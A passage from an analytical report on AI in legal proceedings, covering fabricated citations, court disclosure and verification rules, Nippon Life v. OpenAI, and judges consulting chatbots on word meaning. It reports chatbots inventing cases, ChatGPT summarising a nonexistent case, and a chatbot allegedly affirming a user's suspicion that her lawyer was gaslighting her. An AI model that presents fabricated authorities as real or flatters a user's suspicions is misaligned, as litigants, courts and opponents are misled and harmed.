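Later tribunals have mostly been restrained. In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a First-tier Tribunal judge refused HMRC's request to strike out the appeal in a case that involved poor co-operation and inaccurate use of AI. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that Omar Rafique, a former restaurateur disputing a demand for more than £51,000, lost his appeal but avoided contempt. In *HMRC v Gunnarsson*, a dispute over support payments for the self-employed, an Upper Tribunal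 judge warned that the tribunal "may take such matters very seriously" in an appropriate case, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*.

### Does AI widen access to justice?

The best argument for tolerating some errors is that many people without a lawyer could not put their case without AI. Filing a federal civil suit costs $405, far less than a lawyer, but the complaint must explain why the court has power to hear the case and state facts that plausibly support a legal claim. A chatbot can produce a passable draft almost for free. Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for people who lose. He also points out that if more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more of them will win.

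So far, AI seems to have made complaints look better without making them succeed more often. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that self-represented plaintiffs wrote without a court form. Those that looked AI-drafted had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-style complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the AI-style cases were more likely to end before the defendant had answered. He describes AI as giving plaintiffs access to drafting, which may not help them get a remedy.

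The comparison of dismissal rates does not show that AI harmed anyone's case. Lawyers turn down weak claims, and people whose claims they refuse may be especially likely to use a chatbot. The rates also leave out cases that were still pending. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the AI-style cases that ended in a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but the first figure represents about three wins in 47 cases, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

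In *Moore*, the plaintiff's brief argued that she had sued her employer on time, which was true but irrelevant. The trial judge had dismissed her federal claims because she had missed an earlier deadline, which gave her 300 days after the alleged discrimination to complain to the federal agency that handles such cases. Her brief did not address that ground, so she gave up the right to challenge it. AI may not have caused this mistake, but a fluent draft full of citations makes such a gap harder for a layperson to see.

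Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, measured the burden on courts. They analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, and matched them to 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing. Detailed docket records were available for 54 of the 94 federal trial courts, and those 54 courts handle about 80% of self-represented cases.

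For each court, Shah and Levy added up the entries made in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the total was 158% above its average before capable chatbots, and over the whole period since late 2022 it averaged 64% above that level. Much of the increase must come from there being more cases, since Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented filings rose by about 55% over a similar period. The figures are therefore much better evidence that courts have more to read than that each litigant files more.

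Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before capable chatbots were available, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. If they sampled each year equally, the 2026 figure is based on about 200 complaints and could be off by five percentage points either way. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in cases, because everyone gained access to it at once, so there was no comparison group.

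Opponents bear costs too. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers. An employer must pay someone to answer each suit, even a hopeless one. Judges can order the litigant to repay those costs, but the employer may recover little if the litigant has no money.

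Judges can reduce this burden without keeping people out of court. Requiring copies of the cited cases, as in *Thornton*, makes the litigant check the citations and lets the claim proceed. This requirement would not address long filings with accurate citations or none, which Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) lists among judges' concerns.

### Suing the chatbot's maker

If a litigant can't pay for the harm and didn't understand the risk, the company that supplied the chatbot is an obvious alternative defendant. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed by a litigant's opponent in a Chicago federal court in March 2026, is one of the first cases to test that idea.

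The complaint by Nippon Life (2026), a US insurer, concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she could not. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion.

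Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second lawsuit and filed more than 50 motions, requests and similar papers in that case within a year. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them. One cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision of a South Carolina federal court, but Nippon's lawyers found only unrelated cases at that citation. When they asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it produced a summary.

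Nippon claims that OpenAI intentionally induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process for revenge, and practised law in Illinois without a licence. Under Illinois case law, practising law can include preparing court papers and giving legal advice. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

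OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT to represent herself. It also said the judge in Dela Torre's own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* adds that OpenAI called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice".

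Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for presenting ChatGPT as useful while denying that it knows anything. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a book of legal forms is useful without knowing anything. But a book of forms can't comment on a letter from the reader's own lawyer, and Nippon complains partly that ChatGPT did.

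In reply, Nippon shifted its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. It argued that product liability law makes a company liable for its tools, that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. But Nippon's original complaint contains no product liability claim, and the dates it gives weaken the claim that OpenAI induced the breach. Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer about challenging the settlement on 3 January 2025, four days before she allegedly showed ChatGPT the lawyer's reply.

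The licensing claim may be stronger, but Nippon based it on a law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish explains that a later Illinois law, passed in 1917 against corporations providing legal services, fits OpenAI better. He thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

A win for Nippon would give AI companies a strong reason to stop their chatbots from drafting court papers, including for people with good claims and no lawyer. Such a win would compensate opponents but would not help a litigant who lost a case by trusting a chatbot. New York legislators have considered a bill that comes closer to helping these litigants, by barring chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and letting affected users sue.

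## Must anyone tell the court that AI was used?

Whether anyone must tell a court that AI was used depends on the court and often on the kind of document. Disclosure rules in some courts require people to say that they used AI. Verification rules in others require people to confirm that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately described, whether or not they used AI. A few courts ban AI for certain documents, and many rely on the existing duties of whoever signs a filing.

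The table gives one example of each approach. The Florida wording comes from *In re Amendments to Florida Rule 2.515* (No. SC2026-0673), a 2026 decision of the Supreme Court of Florida. The other examples appear in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales.

| Approach | Example | Operative words |
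|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Local rule of the federal trial court for northern Texas | A brief prepared with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page" |
| Verification rule | Florida's rule 2.515 | Each signer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" |
| Ban for certain documents | Practice note of the New South Wales Supreme Court, as the Civil Justice Council summarises it | The witness must declare that AI "was not used in generating" the statement's content |
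| Existing duties alone | Guidance for judges in England and Wales | There is "no reason why a legal representative ought to refer to" responsible use of AI |

The English guidance says that whether lawyers must tell the court they used AI depends on context. It also says judges may sometimes need to ask lawyers to confirm that they have checked citations found with a chatbot.

### From standing orders to Florida's statewide rule

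In the United States, many of the requirements come from individual judges, whose standing orders cover all the cases assigned to them. The orders vary widely. In northern Texas, a lawyer who used generative AI must say so under a set heading, and the judge can then ask which parts it produced. In Philadelphia, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order of May 2025 requires anyone who used generative AI for a filing to disclose it, mark the generated passages, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation to the law or the record.

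Arteaga's order combines disclosure with verification, but only people who used AI must provide the certificate. Someone who copied a false citation from an old brief would not have to provide one, although Rule 11 would still apply to them.

Florida had a similar variety of local orders until 2026. Over several months, some of its judicial circuits (regional trial courts) ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida called these orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. On 28 May 2026 it amended the statewide rule on signatures, and in a companion order it barred local courts from imposing AI disclosure or certification requirements. Both changes took effect on 15 June. Local courts may still warn people about AI and the penalties for inaccurate filings.

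The new rule covers both lawyers and unrepresented people. Signers in Florida already represented that there were good grounds for a document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause on authorities has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believes a fake case is real still makes a false representation. After giving the signer notice and a hearing, a judge may impose a penalty ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

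The scope of "accurately cited" is less clear. The phrase plainly covers a wrong volume number, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a real case cited for a proposition it doesn't support. The Federal Court of Australia avoids this problem in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), where it expects confirmation that authorities "exist and support the proposition stated". Florida's new clause also covers only legal authorities, so it would not have applied to the invented witnesses in the New Mexico murder appeal, although the older requirement of good grounds might have.

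### Canada's declaration rule

The Federal Court of Canada has one of the best-documented disclosure rules, which it issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024. The current version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains AI-generated content. The declaration would typically say that AI generated content in, for example, paragraphs 20 to 30.

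Filers must declare AI when its role "resembles that of a co-author", but need not when it only suggested changes to a person's own text. Justice Alan Diner suggested that filers ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior, Schmitz (2024) reports in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after checking that every case is real.

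Very few people have declared that they used AI. By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Chief Justice Paul Crampton put the number for all of 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, according to National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. He said that people were either not using AI, unaware of the rule or deliberately ignoring it.

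The number using AI was probably higher. Schmitz (2025) reports in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* that Crampton later said more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. Some of those people may use AI only in ways that the notice exempts. But if even 1% of filings in 2024 contained AI-generated text, about 280 needed a declaration, and at most 1.4% of those had one.

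The penalties have been small. In June 2025 the court for the first time ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally, in the amount of $100, for failing to disclose AI use. Crampton warned that higher awards or contempt proceedings could follow.

The bigger difficulty is finding out who has broken the rule. The lawyer in *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), the case that led to the $100 order, had cited two fake cases. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), his use of AI came to light after the court could not locate some of his authorities. A lawyer who uses AI, checks the output and says nothing therefore runs almost no risk of being caught. Those who are caught have usually filed something false, which the court could have penalised anyway. In its summary of another Federal Court decision, Canadian Lawyer describes the failure to verify the content as "of even greater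 importance" than the missing declaration.

Most Canadian courts and tribunals don't ask parties to disclose AI use. Macintosh Zheng (2026) found in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* that 167 of the 249 had no AI policy for parties, 19 required disclosure, and six banned some uses. Ontario's civil courts instead require every written argument to include a certificate that its authorities are authentic.

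### Does disclosure help the reader?

The main argument for disclosure is that readers then know where to check more carefully. Crampton thinks an opponent who knows AI was used may check every citation "instead of just assuming" that a case cited by a lawyer exists. Diner expects opposing lawyers to do most of this checking.

For this to work, a declaration has to separate the filings that need extra checking from those that don't. Suppose 60 of 100 briefs contain AI-generated text and six of those 60 cite a fake case. If all 60 carry a declaration, an opponent can check those and safely skip the other 40. But if only the two most careful users declare, checking their briefs will turn up nothing, and readers may trust the other 98 more than they should. Once nearly every brief contains some AI-generated text, declarations give the reader very little information, even if everyone complies.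 The Canadian figures look most like the case in which only two people declare.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as using AI. The Civil Justice Council's working group thought courts were "rapidly approaching a point" where it might be difficult to tell when and how someone had used it. Diner said the Canadian notice does not cover legal research software, but products such as CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI are both research software and generative AI. Official bodies also disagree about simple tasks. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since September, requires parties to disclose every use of AI for transcription. The Civil Justice Council's interim report classed transcription as an administrative use that needs no declaration.

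Some people, like Tahir Mohammed when he cited *Horleston* to the Upper Tribunal, may not know that they have used AI. A disclosure rule would not have prompted him to declare anything, but a rule requiring him to look up the case would have exposed the error.

Honest users also have a reason not to declare AI use, because a declaration invites the other side to check their work more closely. Macintosh Zheng recommends that courts promise not to hold a declaration against anyone, since otherwise some litigants may stay silent. The Federal Court of Canada made that promise in May 2024 and still received almost no declarations. Fear of the judge may therefore not be the main obstacle, or the promise may be too narrow, since opponents and clients can still think less of the work.

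The Ninth Circuit pointed out in *Lnu* that a false citation does the same harm whoever invented it. This favours rules that apply whether or not the filer used AI. Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, sees no good reason to require a declaration when a person has properly checked the content.

The Federal Court of Canada has a better argument, based on fairness. Lawyers already owe duties to the court that people representing themselves do not, but an AI rule only for unrepresented people would be unfair, so the court required the same declaration from everyone. But Florida's verification rule also applies to everyone, and it doesn't require people to work out whether their software counts as AI.

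A lawyer who pastes an opponent's confidential documents into a public chatbot may breach a duty even if every word of the output is accurate. Verifying the output cannot prevent this harm, and disclosing the use of AI might reveal it, but only afterwards. Some Canadian tribunals have banned the practice directly. British Columbia's Health Professions Review Board forbids parties to put any part of the case record into an AI tool, and the Canadian International Trade Tribunal bars lawyers from entering other parties' confidential information.

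Disclosure makes more sense when a judge has a particular reason to ask for it, as the Tenth Circuit did after the invented citations in *Moore*. British Columbia's Provincial Court requires disclosure when a judge requests it. The Federal Court of Australia can also demand disclosure, and expects everyone to be able to say which AI they used, how and why. Disclosure on request lets honest users work normally while still giving a judge who cannot find a cited case a way to get an answer.

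A weakness of verification rules is that people can sign without checking, as Peter LoDuca did in *Mata*. Their advantage is that anyone can test the signer's statement by looking up the case, whereas it is very hard to prove that AI wrote a paragraph. People without lawyers may also need to be told how to check. Canada's Social Security Tribunal tells them to search legal databases for each case and explains that a case they cannot find may not exist.

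No published study seems to have measured whether either kind of rule reduces false citations. The evidence on disclosure mainly concerns compliance, and the Canadian experience is discouraging. Florida would be a good place to study this effect, because some of its circuits required disclosure before June 2026 and others did not. Researchers could randomly sample filings from both groups, before and after the change, and check every citation.

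### Why courts treat witness evidence more strictly

Several courts that let lawyers draft arguments with AI restrict or ban its use in witness statements. An opponent can check a legal argument against published law, so it makes little difference who thought of it. But a witness statement is supposed to record what one person remembers, which an opponent can't look up.

Suppose a witness tells her lawyer, "I think the van was blue, but it was getting dark." A chatbot asked to tidy this up might write, "The van was blue." The new sentence is clearer and may be true, but it leaves out the doubt that an opposing lawyer would want to ask about. The witness may sign it because it sounds close enough.

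Under existing English rules, witness statements should be in the witness's own words if practicable, even when lawyers draft them. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, a lawyer may draft a trial statement but must not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said. The rules there also guard against leading questions. The Civil Justice Council's interim report warned that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless someone was required to keep a record of the interview.

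Lawyers polished witness statements long before chatbots, and responses to the Civil Justice Council's consultation were divided on whether AI needs its own rule. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*, the council's working group acknowledged in July 2026 that many of the worries overlapped with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence. But the group also reported concern that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that were not immediately apparent.

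Two Australian courts have set different rules. The New South Wales practice note requires witnesses to state that AI did not generate the content of their affidavits (sworn written statements). In exceptional cases, the court may permit AI for material attached to a statement. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but must confirm in the text that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant.

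The Federal Court of Australia, which hears cases under national law, relies more on disclosure. Under its practice note of April 2026, a disclosure must appear at the start of a document if AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relied on, or created images or recordings for the court. Disclosure is also required if using AI might reasonably affect whether the evidence is admissible or how the court assesses it. Lawyers do not normally have to disclose AI use in submissions, but the court expects them to have checked the authorities and evidence they cite.

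### What England and Wales may adopt

The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, also separates evidence from argument. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the report makes 15 recommendations, to be carried out partly through a new practice direction (a set of instructions that supplements the court rules). The main recommendations on disclosure are:

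| Document | Would anyone have to declare AI use? |
|---|---|
| Statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | No; the lawyer remains responsible for accuracy |
| Witness statement from a witness of fact | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert report | The expert declares AI that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |

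These are still recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to turn them into rules. The working group rejected a general duty to name the AI tool used. In its interim report, it had worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. The group also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*), although it had suggested in the interim report that a rule on such applications might help.

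Experts would get more freedom than other witnesses because a court wants their analysis, and AI may be a legitimate part of it. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, 20% said they had used AI in that role. An opponent who does not know that an expert used AI cannot question the expert about how it affected the result.

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the proposed declaration for ordinary witnesses concerns AI's effect on the statement rather than the tool used. This avoids some of the difficulty of defining AI, because a witness could still use transcription software. But the meaning of "influenced" is unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research might count. If a solicitor uses AI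 to summarise a thousand emails and then asks the witness about the five it selected, the summary has arguably shaped the evidence, even though the witness wrote every word.

Enforcement may be harder than in Canada, where fake citations revealed some people's undisclosed use of AI. There is no such clue when AI smoothly rewords a witness's recollection. But a witness who knowingly signs a false declaration risks contempt of court, which many people will take more seriously than a $100 costs order. An opposing lawyer can also ask the witness in court how the statement was written.

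The working group's terms of reference covered lawyers and experts but not people representing themselves, which left a large gap. It recommended that the Civil Justice Council and the rule committee consider guidance for these litigants "as a matter of urgency". The interim report had said that requiring a declaration from them might alert the judge to possible errors, but that they might ignore the requirement. They may also depend on AI more than anyone else in court. The English guidance for judges says that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some of them have, and that judges who suspect AI use should ask what checks the litigant has made.

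## May a judge consult a chatbot?

Judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Colombia may use chatbots for some of their work but may not hand over the decision to them. Most of the disagreement is about uses that fall between minor editing and deciding the case. Asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph carries little risk, but a judge who asks whether a claim should succeed may be swayed by the answer even after resolving not to be.

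### Drafting, summaries and research

Translation and editing are the chatbot uses furthest removed from deciding a case, because the judge can compare the new text with the original. A judge who cannot read the original language cannot make that comparison, and needs a human translator for anything important.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Deciding first protects the parties, but it doesn't remove every risk. Judges sometimes change their minds when they try to write out their reasons and find them unconvincing. A language model can produce fluent reasons for either result, so a judge who leaves the first draft to it may miss flaws that writing the draft would have revealed.

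In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise documents. The parties were arguing about what the tax authority had to hand over, and he decided the point on paper, without hearing witnesses. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them and did no legal research with AI. He also stated that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

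McNall chose a suitable case, since he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. But a summary can mislead by leaving something out, and a judge who only checks its sentences against the documents will not notice what is missing. To find the omission, the judge must read the documents in full, which uses up much of the time the summary saved.

Judge Howard of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals described a separate problem, confidentiality, in *Ross v. United States* (2025). His court announces which judges will hear an appeal only a week beforehand. If a judge uploads the briefs earlier to a tool that keeps its users' data, anyone with access to that data could learn who is on the panel. A draft ruling could leak before the parties see it, and an unredacted record could expose children's names. Howard thought that tools with strong security could avoid these dangers. The version of Copilot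 Chat that the English courts provide to judges is meant to be such a tool.

Legal research is even closer to the decision, because it determines which rules the judge considers. A judge who asks a chatbot for precedents runs the same risk as a lawyer of getting invented or misdescribed cases, but has no opponent to catch the mistake before the ruling is issued.

### How many US judges use AI?

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the first survey of a random sample of US federal judges. The sample was 502 of the 1,738 judges then serving, made up of 92 bankruptcy, 177 magistrate, 182 district and 51 appeals judges (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Of these, 112 replied between 2 and 19 December 2025. Rodriguez is a co-author of the survey.

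Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the judges who replied to a survey had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use among both judges and their staff. About a third of the judges let their staff use AI.

Only 22% of the sampled judges replied, so these figures may not describe federal judges as a whole. At least 68 of the 112 respondents had used AI. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used it, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but random selection cannot narrow the range, because the judges chose whether to answer. The usual margin of error, about nine percentage points either way for a group this size, does not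 account for this self-selection.

The direction of the bias is also unclear. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise the figure. Others may have used AI but not admitted it, even anonymously, which would lower it. Bloomberg Government adds that bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, so the replies overrepresent them unless the researchers adjusted for it. The survey is good evidence that dozens of federal judges have tried AI, but much weaker evidence that most have.

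### Newsom and the trampoline

Judges must often decide what an ordinary word means in a contract or statute. US courts generally give words their everyday meaning unless the text signals a technical one, and they usually look for that meaning in dictionaries. Judge Kevin Newsom has proposed that courts also consult chatbots.

He first did so in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided in May 2024. Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's yard. He dug a pit, built a retaining wall and added a decorative wooden cap. His insurer refused to cover a claim against him over an injury on the trampoline, and the parties disputed whether the job was "landscaping" under his policy.

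Newsom spent hours on the word "landscaping". Some dictionary definitions centred on plants, which would leave out paths and lighting. Others required an aesthetic purpose, but he had once regraded his own yard for purely practical reasons and considered that landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, though he could not explain why.

He wondered aloud, half-joking, how ChatGPT would answer, and one of his law clerks typed in "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but a less definite answer about the trampoline.

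None of this affected the result. Snell lost because he had declared in his insurance application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. Newsom agreed and wrote a concurring opinion about the question the court no longer had to answer.

His main argument was that language models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, including advertisements, news stories, blogs and online chatter. Since ordinary meaning is supposed to reflect how people use words, a program built to predict those uses should contain evidence of it. He added that the models use context to distinguish a word's senses, such as a baseball bat from the animal, and that anyone can use them cheaply. Judges have no time to survey the public. Collections of text compiled for linguistic research are an alternative, but critics object that the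 compilers have too much discretion over what to include.

Newsom also argued that chatbots could make interpretation more open. Judges already choose among dictionary definitions and rarely explain the choice. He published his prompts and the answers in full, and recommended that others do the same. He wanted judges to use the output alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools, and rejected asking a chatbot for a definition and applying it mechanically.

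He came to regret the second question. A dictionary can describe how people use "landscaping", but it cannot be used to look up whether a particular trampoline counts. Asking the chatbot that question moves from the meaning of the word towards the outcome of the case, even if the two prompts look much alike.

### Thirty answers about physical restraint

In September 2024, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) had to decide in *United States v. Deleon* whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, which would call for a heavier sentence under the federal sentencing guidelines. The court's earlier decisions required it to answer yes. Judge Newsom followed them but thought they were wrong, because pointing a gun involves no physical contact or confinement.

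He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. The usual method is to look up each word and combine the definitions, which works for "physically restrained" but not for a phrase like "white noise". He thought language models might be better with such phrases, and asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The answer referred to limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device. Anthropic's Claude gave much the same definition. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and structured differently. This worried him because a printed dictionary does not change between readings.

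So on 9 August 2024 he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini the same question ten times each, opening a new chat each time to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. The 30 answers differed in length, examples and phrasing, but as he read them, all required some tangible force, whether from a person's body or from an object such as handcuffs.

Newsom attributed the variation in answers to how chatbots choose words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely one. At zero, it nearly always picks the most likely word, so repeated answers are almost identical. Consumer chatbots normally use a higher setting. One of his clerks set the temperature to zero in a developer's version of OpenAI's software and got essentially the same definition again.

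He went further and called the variation "a virtue rather than a vice". If a researcher asked every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, their answers would also differ in their details but share a common core, and he regarded that core as the ordinary meaning.

The comparison with a survey treats two kinds of variation as one. In a survey, answers differ because people differ. When one model answers ten times, the amount of variation depends partly on a setting, called temperature, that its developer chose for other reasons. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more uniform but doesn't change how much the public agrees. Repetition is a useful check on whether a model answers consistently, but ten runs are few. If a model gave an importantly different definition one time in ten, a judge who ran it ten times would have about a 35% chance of never seeing it.

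Small differences can also matter more than Newsom allowed. Claude's first answer in the experiment listed "blocking their path" as a form of physical restraint, and its next two did not. That made no difference in Deleon's case, but Judge Rosenbaum's separate opinion there mentions a First Circuit decision, *United States v. Wallace*, in which robbers pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path. For a judge deciding *Wallace*, the answers would have differed on the fact in dispute.

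### Is a chatbot's answer evidence of ordinary meaning?

Newsom conceded that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models learned from. He also worried that people with less access to the internet, including many in poor and rural communities, contribute less of that text. He replied that dictionaries have similar faults, because their editors choose which sources to read and those sources are also written.

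That reply deals with half of the problem. Developers also train chatbots to give helpful, cautious and well-organised answers, so the output reflects the company's preferences as well as public usage. A dictionary's editors have preferences too, but their entry stays in print, where both sides can read and argue about it. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini by the time the court decided *Snell*, so the losing party could not have repeated the test on the same product.

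The models also learned mainly from recent text. This matters little for a 2017 policy like Snell's, but much more for a statute from 1868, whose words should carry the meaning they had then. Newsom hoped that engineers would find a way to limit a query to text from a particular period. The models can also miss regional meanings. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted hat.

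Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because a judge can get a different answer without realising that the prompt caused it. Newsom advised trying several prompts on several models and reporting the whole range of answers. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' judgments matched people's only weakly to moderately. Newer models may do better, but a judge who relies on one would need evidence that it does.

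A judge can also easily try different prompts until one gives a convenient answer. Newsom pointed out that judges can shop for dictionaries in the same way, and that publishing the prompts makes it harder to shop for those. But a judge could still leave some prompts out. To guard against this, the judge could commit to the wording in advance, or let each party propose a prompt and run them all.

This would also answer the objection that the parties get no chance to reply. Snell and his insurer could read the chatbot's answers only when the court issued its opinion. Federal Rule of Evidence 201 lets a party be heard when a judge accepts a fact about the case without proof, but it does not cover the meaning of a word, which courts generally treat as a question of law. Judges have always been free to consult a dictionary without asking the parties, but the parties can anticipate that and usually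 quote dictionaries themselves, as Snell did. They cannot easily anticipate a judge's private conversation with a chatbot. Sending them the prompts and answers before the ruling, with a week to comment, would be a small burden.

Reactions to Newsom's opinions have been mixed. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a student note in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, concludes that practical problems make wide adoption undesirable for now, but predicts that more judges will try the models and so recommends how to use them. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, in the magazine *Colorado Lawyer*, is more favorable and treats the models as useful though prone to error and bias.

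Chatbots seem most defensible here as a way to find possible meanings of a word. If an answer suggests a meaning the judge had missed, the judge can look for real examples of it and invite argument. The suggestion can be useful even if the model does not accurately reflect how the public uses the word, but counting ten matching answers as ten votes for a definition relies on that accuracy.

### A dog in a hot car

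In *Ross*, two judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals asked ChatGPT factual questions while disagreeing about a conviction for animal cruelty. How people write has at least some connection to what a word means, but not to what happened in a particular car.

Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). No witness gave the temperature inside the car. An animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine", but said that staying longer could have been fatal. The prosecution argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, held that common knowledge could not make up for the missing evidence, and the court ordered an acquittal.

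Judge Deahl dissented. To test his sense of what everyone knows, he asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98 degrees with the windows down a few inches. The answer began with "Yes" and described the conditions as "very harmful". His three law clerks each asked the same question and got an unequivocal yes. He then asked about an earlier case, *Jordan*, in which the court had reversed a conviction over a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). This time the answer was that it depended on several factors. Deahl thought the two answers matched the right legal results.

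Shanker tried the method on another precedent, *Long*, in which the court had held that a jury could not find beyond reasonable doubt that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 without evidence of such things as its mileage and maintenance. ChatGPT told him that such a car would probably have been worth between $3,000 and $5,000. If a confident answer were enough, the court would have decided *Long* the other way. Deahl responded by asking ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt". It said this was likely but depended on mileage and condition, which was much closer to the court's answer.

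Both judges found support in the same product by choosing their questions. Deahl's second question was arguably better because it included the legal standard. But a judge who keeps rewording a question until the answer matches a precedent has learned more about how wording affects the answer than about the car.

Deahl's question about Cinnamon also left out a disputed fact. The majority thought the car had been in the shade, while Deahl thought it had been in nearly full sun, so the answer could not help settle that disagreement. The answer also added a factual claim, that such a car can exceed 120°F within minutes, which Ross's lawyer could have challenged on cross-examination if a witness had made it.

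Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it can also name the forty-first element of the periodic table, which is not common knowledge. He argued only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. Shanker shared his doubts about the tool. He cited government and kennel-club web pages to show that assumptions about heat and fur might be wrong, but declined to rely on the pages because "adversarial testing at trial could well have debunked them". A chatbot's answer deserves at least as much caution, since it often gives no source to test.

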